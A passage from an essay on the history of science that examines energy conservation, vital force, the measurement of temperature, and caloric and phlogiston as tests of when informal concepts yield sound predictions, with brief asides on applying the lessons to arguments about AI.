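| Joule, 1850 | 424 metres | 1% too low |
| Modern | 427 metres | |

Once physicists had this number, they could rule out much more. Falling 43 metres can warm a waterfall's water by only about a tenth of a degree, so a traveller who reports that the fall warmed it by a whole degree is mistaken.

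Other scientists did not welcome the new principle. Mach recalls that Germany's leading physics journal rejected Mayer's paper and that Helmholtz's treatise did no better, although the narrower principle that perpetual motion is impossible was respectable by then. He thought most people later accepted the new principle simply because it worked. He considered this risky because Joseph Black's theory of caloric had also led to great discoveries, but later kept people from seeing facts that didn't fit it.

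An agreed definition came later still. In 1884 the philosophy faculty at Göttingen set a prize question that asked, among other things, which kinds of energy physicists should distinguish and how to define each one. Planck's monograph was his entry, and it took second prize. The judges complained that he had shown how to use the energy principle in each field of physics without giving a general answer to that question. By then physicists had been relying on the principle for almost forty years. This is good evidence for the second step of the defence from precedent, that a concept can support sound predictions without a precise definition.

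An obvious objection is that if energy can take new forms, physicists can rescue its conservation from any result that appears to violate it by inventing another form. They seemed to do this after finding that electrons left certain radioactive nuclei with less energy than the nuclei had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up conservation for individual events, but Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that a particle nobody had seen carried away the missing energy.

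Pauli's suggestion was risky, because the particle had to carry exactly the missing energy every time, and experimenters might have looked for it and found nothing. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. A few years later, Richard Feynman told his students in *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* that the law of conservation of energy had no known exception.

### What justified the early confidence

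An early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, *Perpetual Movement*, doubts that anyone would build a perpetual motion machine, because people had tried and failed and because the principles of mechanics suggested that it was impossible. Its mechanical argument is that bodies acting on one another never increase the total motion in any one direction. Both this premise and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Two bodies that push each other apart can both gain speed while their motions in opposite directions cancel.

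The failed attempts were some evidence that later ones would fail too, but not strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 inventors had tried and failed. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance about how often attempts succeed, gives the next inventor a 1 in 302 chance of success. But the chance that the next 300 inventors all fail is 301/601, so the rule gives about an even chance that at least one of them succeeds. The failures were also evidence mainly about the designs people had tried, which were mostly wheels with weights on them. An inventor with a new idea about magnets could reasonably have thought that the record didn't apply.

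The rule's success in unrelated problems was a much better reason to trust it. Stevin's slopes and Huygens's swinging rods have little in common, but in each case the rule gave one definite answer that a simple experiment could have contradicted. A false rule might have been right once by luck, but probably not repeatedly. Mach thought that experience and the study of mechanics had both contributed to people's confidence in the rule, along with a purely logical element that earlier writers had neglected.

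But all of these problems involved heavy objects. In 1824, Sadi Carnot extended the ban on perpetual motion by using it to reason about heat engines. Physicists could not know from slopes and pendulums that the ban would hold for steam or electricity, and it took measurements like Joule's to establish that it did. Yudkowsky has compared some of his claims about AI to the claim that a perpetual motion machine won't work. Both the earlier successes and a separate check in each new field now support that claim about perpetual motion.

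### Vital force

Vitalists did clearly rule out one thing: making the compounds found in living things from inorganic matter. Many chemists in the early nineteenth century expected that nobody would do it, because they thought only a living body had the required force. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a compound found in urine, from silver cyanate and ammonium chloride. Generations of textbooks presented this as the experiment that destroyed vitalism.

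Historians have corrected the story, which Douglas McKie called a chemical legend in 1944. Wöhler's cyanates came from animal material such as horn and blood, so a vitalist could answer that a living body had already done the essential work. Wöhler raised this point himself in a letter to his teacher, Jöns Jacob Berzelius. Urea was also a waste product, which made it easy to treat as a borderline case. The prohibition lost support over several decades. Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid in 1845 by a route that began with carbon and sulphur, and Marcellin Berthelot went on to make many more organic compounds. Chemists could find out that this version of vital force was wrong because it ruled something out.

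The case of nerve signals is less clear. Johannes Müller, the leading German physiologist of his day, believed in vital force, and in his handbook of the 1830s he doubted that anyone would ever measure the signals' speed. His reason was that astronomers had timed light over enormous distances, while a body offers only a metre or two.

His former student Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal in 1850, using a frog's calf muscle and the nerve attached to it. He stimulated the nerve first close to the muscle and then further away, and timed how much later the muscle contracted in the second case. Over 50 to 60 millimetres of nerve, the delay was between one and two thousandths of a second. A signal that covers 54 millimetres in 0.002 seconds travels at 27 metres a second, about Helmholtz's average and less than a tenth of the speed of sound.

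Müller was wrong, but it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction of vitalism. His doubt was mainly a practical one about distances, and a vital force could have carried the signal at any speed. That was also the flaw in the concept, since neither 27 metres a second nor 27,000 would have counted against it.

Müller's belief in vital force did not do much harm to his physiology. In 1831 he showed in frogs that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry commands for movement and the rear roots carry sensation. Meckel was another vitalist who did good work, and Vickers examined his prediction of gill slits in human embryos. Müller also trained the men who turned against vital force. The biographical entry *Helmholtz, Hermann von* describes how Helmholtz joined Ernst Brücke and Emil du Bois-Reymond in Müller's circle. With Karl Ludwig they formed the "1847 school", which wanted to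 base physiology on the methods of physics and chemistry and rejected explaining life by nonphysical forces.

Helmholtz rejected vital forces because a force that could warm an animal's body or move its limbs without using anything up would make the animal a perpetual motion machine. Anyone who accepted the conservation of energy therefore had to expect that an animal's heat and work came entirely from its food and the oxygen it breathed. Max Rubner tested this in 1894 by keeping a dog in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, for several weeks. The heat it gave off matched the energy of the nutrients it used to within one per cent. A believer in vital force could have accepted either this match or a large discrepancy.

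Lord Kelvin, then William Thomson, helped establish the conservation of energy as a principle for all bodies in the 1850s. But the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying in 1903 that biologists were again accepting something beyond physical and chemical forces, and that "that unknown thing is a vital principle". Kelvin could have used energy conservation to reject a proposed engine without seeing it run, but he could not have used the vital principle to predict what a biologist would fail to find.

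A concept that fails the first test may still seem powerful to the people who use it, because it explains every result once the result is known. The embryologist Hans Driesch is a good example, because his experiments were excellent. In 1891 he separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not work, and he credited a vital agent he called entelechy. But when he and Thomas Hunt Morgan separated the early cells of comb jellies a few years later, they got incomplete larvae. Driesch could say that entelechy had restored the whole in one animal and had been unable to in the other, but the concept would not have helped him predict the result in a species nobody had tried.

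## Could it be measured before it was explained? Heat and temperature

Joule could compare heat with work only because his thermometers could record a slight warming of water. By then people had been building thermometers for more than two centuries, and they still disagreed about what heat was. The second test is whether people could measure a thing before they knew what it was, and whether independent ways of measuring it agreed. Temperature passes, but people made some confident mistakes about it along the way. The worst came from applying the concept outside the range in which anyone had checked it.

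### From warm hands to numbered scales

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in a 2004 book. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book, divides the early history into stages, beginning with the sense of touch. We can rank things as hotter or colder by touch, but not reliably. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

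The next stage was the thermoscope, a tube with no numbered scale, containing a fluid that expands as it gets hotter. It can show that one bath is hotter than another, but not by how much. The fluid settles at the same mark on both sides of the lukewarm basin, so people concluded that they had been wrong to trust their hands.

People trusted thermoscopes because they agreed with touch, and then used them to overrule touch. Chang argues that this is reasonable because a new standard has to agree with the old one only well enough. A thermoscope that rose in snow and fell beside a fire would have been useless, but one that got the obvious cases right could be trusted with the doubtful ones. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the original.

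To turn a ranking into numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, so nobody could tell what the degrees meant. He favoured deep caves and boiling spirit as fixed points. Others proposed melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, the greatest heat of summer, and the hottest water a hand could bear. Anyone with a thermoscope could rule out the worst of these by checking whether the fluid returned to the same mark each time.

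Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how the Royal Society set up a committee in 1776 because the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had found that dissolved air also mattered. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. At normal pressure, the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled.

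Henry Cavendish proposed holding the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature varied much less than the water's. This worked well, and about a century later John Aitken showed that it depended on dust. Without dust, steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing, but nobody had thought of filtering the air. So instrument makers had a reliable standard that they could not fully explain, and they had no way of knowing that it would fail in unusually clean air.

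### Regnault and the circle

Suppose a thermometer maker marks the level of the mercury in melting ice as 0 and in steam as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. If he does the same with alcohol and with water, the three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. According to the NYU notes, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

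At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly as temperature rises. To find out whether mercury does, we would have to heat it to halfway between the fixed points and see whether it had risen exactly half the distance. But to know that its temperature was halfway, we would already need a thermometer we could trust. In general, to infer a hidden quantity X from a visible quantity Y, we need the law that connects them, and we cannot test that law without knowing some values of X.

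De Luc tried to get round this by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees. He reasoned that the mixture should be at 50, so the best thermometer would be the one that read closest to 50. Converted to Celsius, his readings were about 48 for mercury, 42 for alcohol and 24 for water, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees whether the water is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton denied this and thought that the true temperature of the mixture was higher than De Luc's figure. Others thought it was lower, and they couldn't settle the disagreement without a thermometer they already had reason to trust.

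In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any liquid or gas expanded evenly and turned to the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. He reasoned that they must at least agree if they are to give true temperatures. Anyone can check this without a theory of heat, by putting two of them in the same bath and reading both.

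Regnault found that the readings of mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged above the boiling point of water, because glass also expands when heated and each kind expands differently.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
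| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340 °C their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

The test assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, which nobody had proved, though it is hard to see what temperature would be otherwise. It also can't show that a thermometer is right, since all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way. Regnault could not have used it to choose a thermometer if two types had passed but disagreed with each other, or if no type had passed. He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for the small amount of air in its narrow tubes. This did little harm because the correction was small and he was judging the instruments by whether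 their final readings agreed. Granados Mateo points out that one could always think of something else to vary, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

### How measurement split heat from temperature

Long before Regnault, thermometers had changed what people meant by heat. A stone and a cushion left overnight in the same room give the same thermometer reading. The Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek inferred that equal volumes of any two materials in such a room contain equal quantities of heat. Joseph Black, who taught chemistry in Glasgow and then Edinburgh, objected in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* that they had confused the quantity of heat with its intensity. From about 1760, he used mixtures to distinguish the two.

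One of Black's examples came from an experiment that Daniel Fahrenheit had done for Boerhaave. If you mix water at 100 °F with an equal volume of water at 150 °F, you get water at 125 °F. If you use mercury at 150 °F instead of the warmer water, the mixture reaches only 120 °F. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees while warming the water by 20. Black concluded that the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of an equal volume of water. Physicists now express this difference between materials as specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree.

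A thermometer that read 5 degrees low in the middle of its scale could not explain both of Black's results. In the reverse case he described, the water starts at 150 °F and the mercury at 100 °F, and the mixture comes to 130 °F. That is 5 degrees above the midpoint, whereas such a thermometer would have read low both times.

A different kind of experiment also supported Black. A Dr Martin had put equal volumes of water and mercury in front of a fire and found that the mercury warmed almost twice as fast. Most people had expected it to take 13 or 14 times as long as the water, because it is that much denser. Both experiments showed that mercury needs less heat than an equal volume of water to warm by the same amount. Fahrenheit's mixtures implied about two-thirds as much, and Martin's experiment a little over half. The modern figure is about 45 per cent, so the experiments ranked the two liquids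 correctly before the difference was measured accurately.

Black's other discovery was latent heat, the heat a substance takes in as it melts or boils without getting hotter. Most people thought that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to turn to water. Black noticed that if this were true, a thaw would melt a winter's snow almost at once and cause terrible floods. He demonstrated the point in lectures, according to the American Physical Society. He left equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room, and the water warmed by many degrees while most of the ice stayed frozen.

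He also put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F, which is 80 °C. Anyone who thought of heat and temperature as the same thing would expect the mixture to end up near 40 °C, halfway between the two. Black found that it was no hotter than water about to freeze. The calculation for a kilogram of each is short if one unit of heat is the amount that warms a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius:

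1. The hot water can give up 80 units by cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C.
2. Melting the ice takes about 79 units, a figure that Kelvin later credited to Black, with a slight correction by Regnault.
3. That leaves 1 unit to warm 2 kilograms of water, so the mixture ends at about 0.5 °C.

If the hot water had started at 60 °C, its 60 units would have melted only about three-quarters of the ice, leaving the water and the remaining ice at 0 °C.

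Black needed neither a perfect thermometer nor the right theory of heat to get this result. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed by 6 degrees near the middle of the scale, but either was good enough to distinguish 0 from 40. Black wrote of "the matter of heat", and physicists kept his measurements when they later gave up the idea that heat is a fluid. He had shown that the old concept covered at least two things, which nobody could have discovered by defining the word "heat" more carefully.

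Some of Black's contemporaries tried to measure the total heat in a body, and failed. Black's student William Irvine held that this total was the body's capacity for heat multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero, the point at which it would contain no heat. If so, one could calculate absolute zero from the latent heat of ice and the difference in capacity between ice and water. Irvine got −900 °F. The NYU notes report that Lavoisier and Laplace got answers from −600 °C to −14,000 °C, and Dalton's ran from −4,000 °F to −11,000 °F. The true value is −273 °C, or about −460 °F. The results disagreed so widely that people had good reason to suspect the theory behind the calculation, even without a better one.

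### Siberia

Mercury freezes at about −39 °C and boils at about 357 °C, so anyone who wanted a temperature outside that range had to extend the concept of temperature beyond what a mercury thermometer could measure. Johann Gmelin did so without realizing it on an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743. He recorded −120 °F and wrote that the thermometer, unlike the senses, left no doubt of the excessive cold, but the reading was too low because his mercury had frozen and shrunk.

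A second mercury thermometer might well have agreed with Gmelin's, since its mercury would have frozen too. Agreement between instruments of one type is therefore a weak check when the same fault can affect them all. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet made a much better check by using different types. He checked a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into an electric current, against an air thermometer, and used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that, according to the NYU notes. Instruments based on the expansion of a gas, an electric current and the expansion of a liquid work so differently that they were unlikely to share a fault.

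### Wedgwood's clay

Josiah Wedgwood, the Staffordshire potter, needed to measure the heat of kilns that were far too hot for mercury thermometers. The Royal Society (2023) describes how he first judged the heat by changes in the colour of test pieces, then got better results by measuring how much small pieces of clay shrank. After firing a piece, he slid it along a narrowing channel marked in degrees. The further it went, the more it had shrunk and the hotter the kiln had been.

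As a ranking this was useful. His workmen could not see differences in heat that ruined pottery, and the clay revealed them. But Wedgwood also wanted to express his degrees in Fahrenheit's. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), did this with a piece of silver, whose expansion he could measure in the same kind of channel both at ordinary temperatures and in a red-hot oven:

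1. When he heated the silver from 50 °F to the boiling point of water, it expanded by 8 divisions, or one for every 20¼ °F. Between 50 °F and the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, it expanded by one division for every 20 °F.
2. In the oven the silver had expanded by 66 divisions when the clay stood at 2¼ of his own degrees. At 20 °F for each division, that made 1,320 °F above the starting point, or 1,370 °F.
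3. In a hotter oven the silver reached 92 divisions and the clay 6¼ degrees, which he converted to 1,890 °F.
4. So 4 clay degrees equalled 520 °F, and one equalled 130 °F.
5. Silver melted at 28 on the clay scale. That is 21¾ degrees above the second oven reading, and 21¾ × 130 is about 2,827, so silver melted at 4,717 °F.

Silver actually melts at about 1,763 °F. Wedgwood's check in the first step was sound, but it covered only the range in which he could compare silver with mercury. Beyond that range, he assumed that silver kept expanding evenly, and then that clay kept shrinking evenly over more than five times the interval he had compared with silver. The conversion was already wrong in the second oven, where it put the solid piece of silver at 1,890 °F, above its melting point.

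Wedgwood knew he needed a second method. He tried one that Lavoisier and Laplace had just invented, which was to drop a hot object into ice and weigh the meltwater. In three trials with a piece of clay from boiling water, he collected 22 grains of water, then 12, then less than three drops. The meltwater kept refreezing, and by the third trial the clay had frozen to the ice. Wedgwood reported this failure "to my great mortification", but he kept his figures for high temperatures, which now rested on clay and silver alone.

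Other scientists accepted the figures too. According to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*, Wedgwood had no competitor in Europe, and serious doubts arose only after he died in 1795. James Prinsep, who tested metals for the mint at Benares in India, complained in *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* (1828) that every work of chemistry still treated the clay scale as an authority. He knew that Wedgwood's table had even the order of the metals wrong, because it put the melting point of copper below that of silver. If you heat both in one crucible, the silver melts first and flows round the solid copper.

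Prinsep built an air thermometer with a hollow gold bulb. He put the bulb in the furnace, let the expanding air push oil out of a reservoir, and weighed the oil. At the melting point of silver, nearly four-fifths of the air had left the bulb. After throwing out a dozen early trials because of leaks, he put that melting point at 1,830 °F. John Frederic Daniell had measured the expansion of a platinum bar with a pyrometer he described in 1821 and got 2,233 °F, which was 470 degrees too high. He nevertheless wrote in 1830, in *On a new Register-Pyrometer, for measuring the Expansions of Solids*, that the 1821 instrument had corrected "highly erroneous notions" of high temperatures.

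| Method | Melting point of silver | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood: shrinking clay | 4,717 °F | 2,954 °F too high |
| Daniell: expanding platinum | 2,233 °F | 470 °F too high |
| Prinsep: expanding air | 1,830 °F | 67 °F too high |
| Modern value | 1,763 °F | |

Nobody in 1828 had the last row of this table. Chang argues that each of the rival methods was no better founded than Wedgwood's. Daniell had to assume that platinum expands evenly. Prinsep had to assume the same of air, years before Regnault tested air thermometers and at far higher temperatures than Regnault reached. The rivals' main strength was that their results were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's. A careful chemist could therefore conclude that Wedgwood's figure was far too high, but not that Prinsep's was correct, because the rivals still disagreed by hundreds of degrees.

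Chang argues that Wedgwood's question, "How hot is melting silver?", made sense before anyone could answer it. People already knew that a stronger fire is hotter and that hot things warm cooler ones, and they had good reason to think this stayed true inside a kiln. A concept can therefore keep its meaning in a new range even when nobody has a trustworthy number there. The physicist Percy Bridgman's view supports a different reaction to Wedgwood's mistake, which is to say that his question had no meaning. Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is the set of operations we use to measure it, so a different method gives a different concept. On his view, clay degrees and mercury degrees measured two different things that shared a name.

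Chang suggests two conditions for extending a measurement. The new method should fit what people already know about the new range, and it should agree with the old method where the two overlap. Wedgwood's method using silver came close to meeting both, yet he was still wrong by nearly 3,000 degrees, so these conditions are not enough to make a reading far beyond the old range reliable.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

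Even after Regnault, temperature meant the reading of an air thermometer. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, called the air-thermometer scale an arbitrary series of numbered reference points because it depended on the behaviour of one substance. He wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and he based it on Carnot's theory of heat engines. According to that theory, the work that a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between. Thomson defined his degrees so that a unit of heat passing down through any one of them would yield the same amount of work.

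His first attempt did not last. It followed Carnot in treating heat as something that an engine passes on without using up, and Kelvin wrote that turning heat into work was "probably impossible". Joule persuaded him otherwise, and in 1854 he adopted a new definition. Suppose that a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂. Then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give out 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in. If we set the difference between the two temperatures at 100 degrees, water boils at 373 degrees above absolute zero and ice melts at 273. An engine running between melting silver and melting ice would take in about 1,235 units for every 273 it gave out, so silver melts at about 1,235 degrees on this scale. The definition also works at temperatures where mercury boils or glass melts,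 so high temperatures now had an exact meaning.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so physicists still had to connect the definition to real instruments. An ideal gas would also give the absolute temperature, and Joule and Kelvin used this fact to correct thermometers filled with real gas. They forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in, but real gases usually cool a little, and the amount of cooling shows how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The NYU notes give the correction as 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. Joule and Kelvin had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which seems circular. But a 5 per cent error in a correction of 0.4 degrees changes the result by only 0.02 degrees, and physicists could use the corrected thermometer to calculate a better correction.

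The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that establishing that a quantity can be measured comes, in an important sense, before theorizing about it, though not always earlier in time. Regnault's work supports her argument because it outlasted the first precise theory built on it. A body at 200 °C on an air thermometer was at about 180 degrees on Kelvin's 1848 scale, but at about 200.2 on his 1854 scale, counting from the freezing point of water. Kelvin's revision brought his scale closer to what people had already been measuring.

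### A procedure

Someone with an informal concept and no theory of it can follow the same steps:

1. Find a ranking that different observers can reproduce.
2. Find a second method that works on a different principle.
3. Check that the two methods agree wherever both can be used.
4. Trust no reading where only one method reaches.

The second method matters because two methods are unlikely to agree by luck. Suppose a worthless method could put the melting point of silver anywhere between 1,000 °F and 5,000 °F, with every value equally likely. The chance that it lands within 100 degrees of a given result near the middle of that range is 200 in 4,000, or 5 per cent. This calculation doesn't hold if both methods depend on the same doubtful assumption. Anyone who proposes a measure of how strongly an AI optimizes, or how goal-directed it is, therefore needs to compare it with another measure that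 could disagree with it, in systems as capable as the ones the argument is about.

A chemist who followed the last step in 1790 would have had no figures for the heat of a furnace. But he could still have used a ranking, and Prinsep later devised a good one. He mixed silver, gold and platinum in different proportions to make a series of alloys, each harder to melt than the one before, and put small beads of each in a furnace to see which melted. The result meant the same thing in Calcutta as in London. Prinsep numbered his alloys but warned that the steps between them were probably not equal amounts of heat. He used the air thermometer to find the melting point of silver in degrees.

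## Which part of a failed theory made its good predictions? Caloric, phlogiston and the ether

Caloric, phlogiston and the ether all appear in Vickers's catalogue of false theories that made successful predictions, though people often dismiss them as empty words. To judge how much those successes were worth, we need the third test, which is to identify the part of an argument that produces the prediction. Most arguments combine several assumptions, and a correct prediction supports only the ones needed to derive it. Suppose a forecaster uses the concept of a goal to predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen. Anyone who has watched the program play would predict the same, so we learn very little about goals when it does.

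### Laplace and the speed of sound

Isaac Newton calculated the speed of sound, v, from the pressure P and the density ρ of air:

v = √(P/ρ)

Newton calculated the speed of sound as 979 feet per second, but careful experiments gave about 1,142. In the third edition of his *Principia* he made up the difference with a correction for the size of air's particles, which Acoustics Today (2009) calls specious. Whewell reports that Newton also blamed vapours in the air, and that other writers' suggestions were no better.

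Newton's calculation assumes that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave squeezes it. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, which he read to the Academy of Sciences in 1816, Laplace pointed out that squeezed air heats up and therefore pushes back harder. He explained the heating by caloric. In his account, when air warms and expands, some of the caloric it takes in raises its temperature and the rest becomes latent, or hidden. Squeezing the air back to its old volume releases the latent caloric as heat.

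With modern figures, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Suppose that one unit of heat warms some air at 0 °C by one degree when the air cannot expand. If it is free to expand, the same warming takes 1.4 units and the air's volume grows by 1/273.
2. On Laplace's account, the extra 0.4 units are now latent in the air. Squeezing the air by 1/273 releases them.
3. A sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for this heat to escape, so it warms the air by 0.4 degrees.
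4. The squeeze alone raises the pressure by 1/273, as Newton assumed, and the warming raises it by another 0.4/273. The air is therefore 1.4 times as stiff as Newton thought.
5. The speed of sound grows with the square root of the stiffness, so we have to multiply Newton's result by √1.4, or about 1.18.

The corrected formula is v = √(γP/ρ), where γ is the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume.

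Laplace had to estimate γ from measurements by two physicists, La Roche and Bérard, who had cooled equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees. Air at 1.36 times atmospheric pressure gave out 1.24 times as much heat as air at ordinary pressure, from which he calculated a γ of 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. Newton's formula gives a speed of sound of 282.42 metres a second at six degrees. Multiplying by √1.5 gives 345.9 (Laplace printed 345.45), and members of the French Academy had measured 337.18 in 1738. The correction reduced the error from 16 per cent to less than 3. Laplace also worked backwards from the measured speed to get a γ of 1.4254, within 2 per cent of the modern value, and suggested that this might be the most accurate way to find γ.

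This excellent result didn't depend on heat being a fluid. Physicists now think the extra 0.4 units leave the air as work, because the expanding air pushes back the atmosphere. Squeezing the air puts the same amount of work back in. No heat was hidden in the air, but the number and the last three steps stay the same. Laplace could have left out the explanation, since experiments had already shown that air heats up when compressed.

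He relied on caloric much more heavily elsewhere. In 1821, according to the NYU notes, he derived the pressure of a gas from the repulsion between particles of caloric, with the force between two molecules growing as the square of the caloric in each. Whewell observed that this theory depends entirely on heat being material. If heat is vibration, as André-Marie Ampère pointed out, it makes no sense to credit it with a repulsive force. Laplace therefore needed caloric for this derivation but not for the other, so we have to apply the third test to each prediction separately.

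### Carnot's limit on engines

In 1824 Carnot asked how much work an engine could get from heat. He thought steam merely carried caloric, which fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser much as water falls through a mill. *Counting Caloric* suggests that he may have reached many of his conclusions because he thought of heat as matter.

His main conclusion was that no engine can do better than a perfect one, meaning one that can also run in reverse, between the same two temperatures. On Kelvin's absolute scale, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

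1 − T₂/T₁

where T₁ is the temperature of the boiler and T₂ that of the condenser. For boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K, this is 1 − 273/373, or about 27 per cent.

Carnot's proof relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion. If an engine could get 40 units of work from an amount of caloric that gives a perfect engine only 27, we could use 27 of the 40 units to run the perfect engine in reverse, which would return all the caloric to the boiler. We would have 13 units of work left, with everything else as it was at the start, and could repeat this forever.

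The proof wrongly assumes that the better engine delivers to the condenser all the caloric it took from the boiler. An engine turns some of the heat into work. Suppose the better engine takes in 100 units of heat, turns 40 into work and gives out 60. The perfect engine, running in reverse on 27 units of work, takes 73 from the condenser and returns 100 to the boiler. The 13 units of work left over come from the 13 units of heat the condenser has lost, so energy is conserved and Carnot's contradiction disappears.

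Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin repaired the proof around 1850 by adding a new principle. In Kelvin's version, no engine can produce work just by cooling something that is already the coldest thing around. Carnot's conclusion survived, but his own proof depended on the false assumption that heat is indestructible. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that only the true parts of old theories produced their successes. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argues that Carnot didn't need heat to be a material substance. He is right, since heat could in principle be indestructible without being a fluid, but Carnot's proof still needed it to be indestructible.

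### Priestley's red lead

Phlogiston theorists thought that a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston. They could turn a calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal, which they believed was rich in phlogiston. The chemist Richard Kirwan thought that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If he was right, a calx heated in inflammable air should turn into metal and use up the gas.

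In *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), Priestley describes using a burning lens to heat red lead in a vessel of inflammable air that stood over water. The powder turned black and then became liquid lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the air disappeared. In a later trial he reduced 101 ounce measures of inflammable air to two.

Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, follows the philosopher Alan Musgrave in counting this as a striking prediction. Priestley's account is more modest. He had already seen inflammable air blacken hot flint glass, which contains lead, and most of the air disappeared in the process. He wrote that he had "no fixed opinion" when he began, and thought it more likely that the process would leave some other kind of air behind. Still, the experiment could easily have gone against the theory. He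 then tried many other gases, and only ammonia worked as well, which made sense to him because he had previously turned ammonia into inflammable air with electric sparks.

Priestley also tried to find how much phlogiston each metal contained by measuring how much inflammable air it took to make an ounce of the metal. Modern chemists can use atomic weights to calculate how much hydrogen this takes. The figures below are in ounce measures, taking each to be the volume of an ounce of water.

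| Metal | Priestley's result | Modern calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 100 to 108 | 116 |
| Bismuth | 185 | 172 |
| Tin | 377 | 404 |
| Copper | 403, 640 and 909 | 378 |
| Iron | 890 | 645 |

His results for copper depended on how he had prepared the calx, and he knew that in the worst case much of the gas had gone into making something else. His figure for iron is also poor. But the first three figures are within about 15 per cent of the modern values, so whatever he called it, he was measuring something real.

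Priestley wrongly expected the metal to be heavier than the calx because it had absorbed inflammable air (hydrogen). 100 grams of lead oxide makes only about 93 grams of lead, because oxygen leaves the calx and joins the hydrogen to form water. He often tried to weigh the difference, but some of the calx always vaporized. He also missed the water. His 99 ounce measures of hydrogen, about three litres, would have made roughly two grams of water, in a vessel already standing over water. Lavoisier later argued that water must have formed, and Priestley confirmed this by repeating the experiment over mercury.

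### Chang's defence of phlogiston

The more famous problem with weight is that metals get heavier when they burn to a calx, although the theory held that they lost phlogiston. According to Chang, only a few chemists answered that phlogiston had negative weight. Others accepted that something from the air joined the metal as the phlogiston left. In 1784 Henry Cavendish proposed that this was water. He thought inflammable air was water with phlogiston added, and oxygen was water with phlogiston removed. On his account, a burning metal's phlogiston turned oxygen into water, which combined with the calx and made it heavier.

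Cavendish noticed that adding oxygen to a substance "comes to the same thing" as removing its phlogiston and adding water. He thought it would be very hard to decide between the two theories by experiment. Chang thinks this was a fair judgement, partly because Lavoisier's theory had serious faults. Lavoisier believed that oxygen made acids acidic, but hydrochloric acid contains none. His belief led him to expect an acid from burning inflammable air. He tried in 1777, 1781 and 1782, and failed each time. He also thought that the heat of a fire came from caloric in oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns well without air. Its oxygen comes from a solid, which by his theory should have held little caloric to release.

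Chang also argues that Lavoisier's famous successes after 1783, such as getting hydrogen from steam and hot metal, follow equally well from Cavendish's theory. Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* criticises this whole reading of the episode. Even if Chang is right, his argument shows that a sensible chemist could have kept phlogiston in 1784 but doesn't show that the substance exists.

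### Phlogiston and electrons

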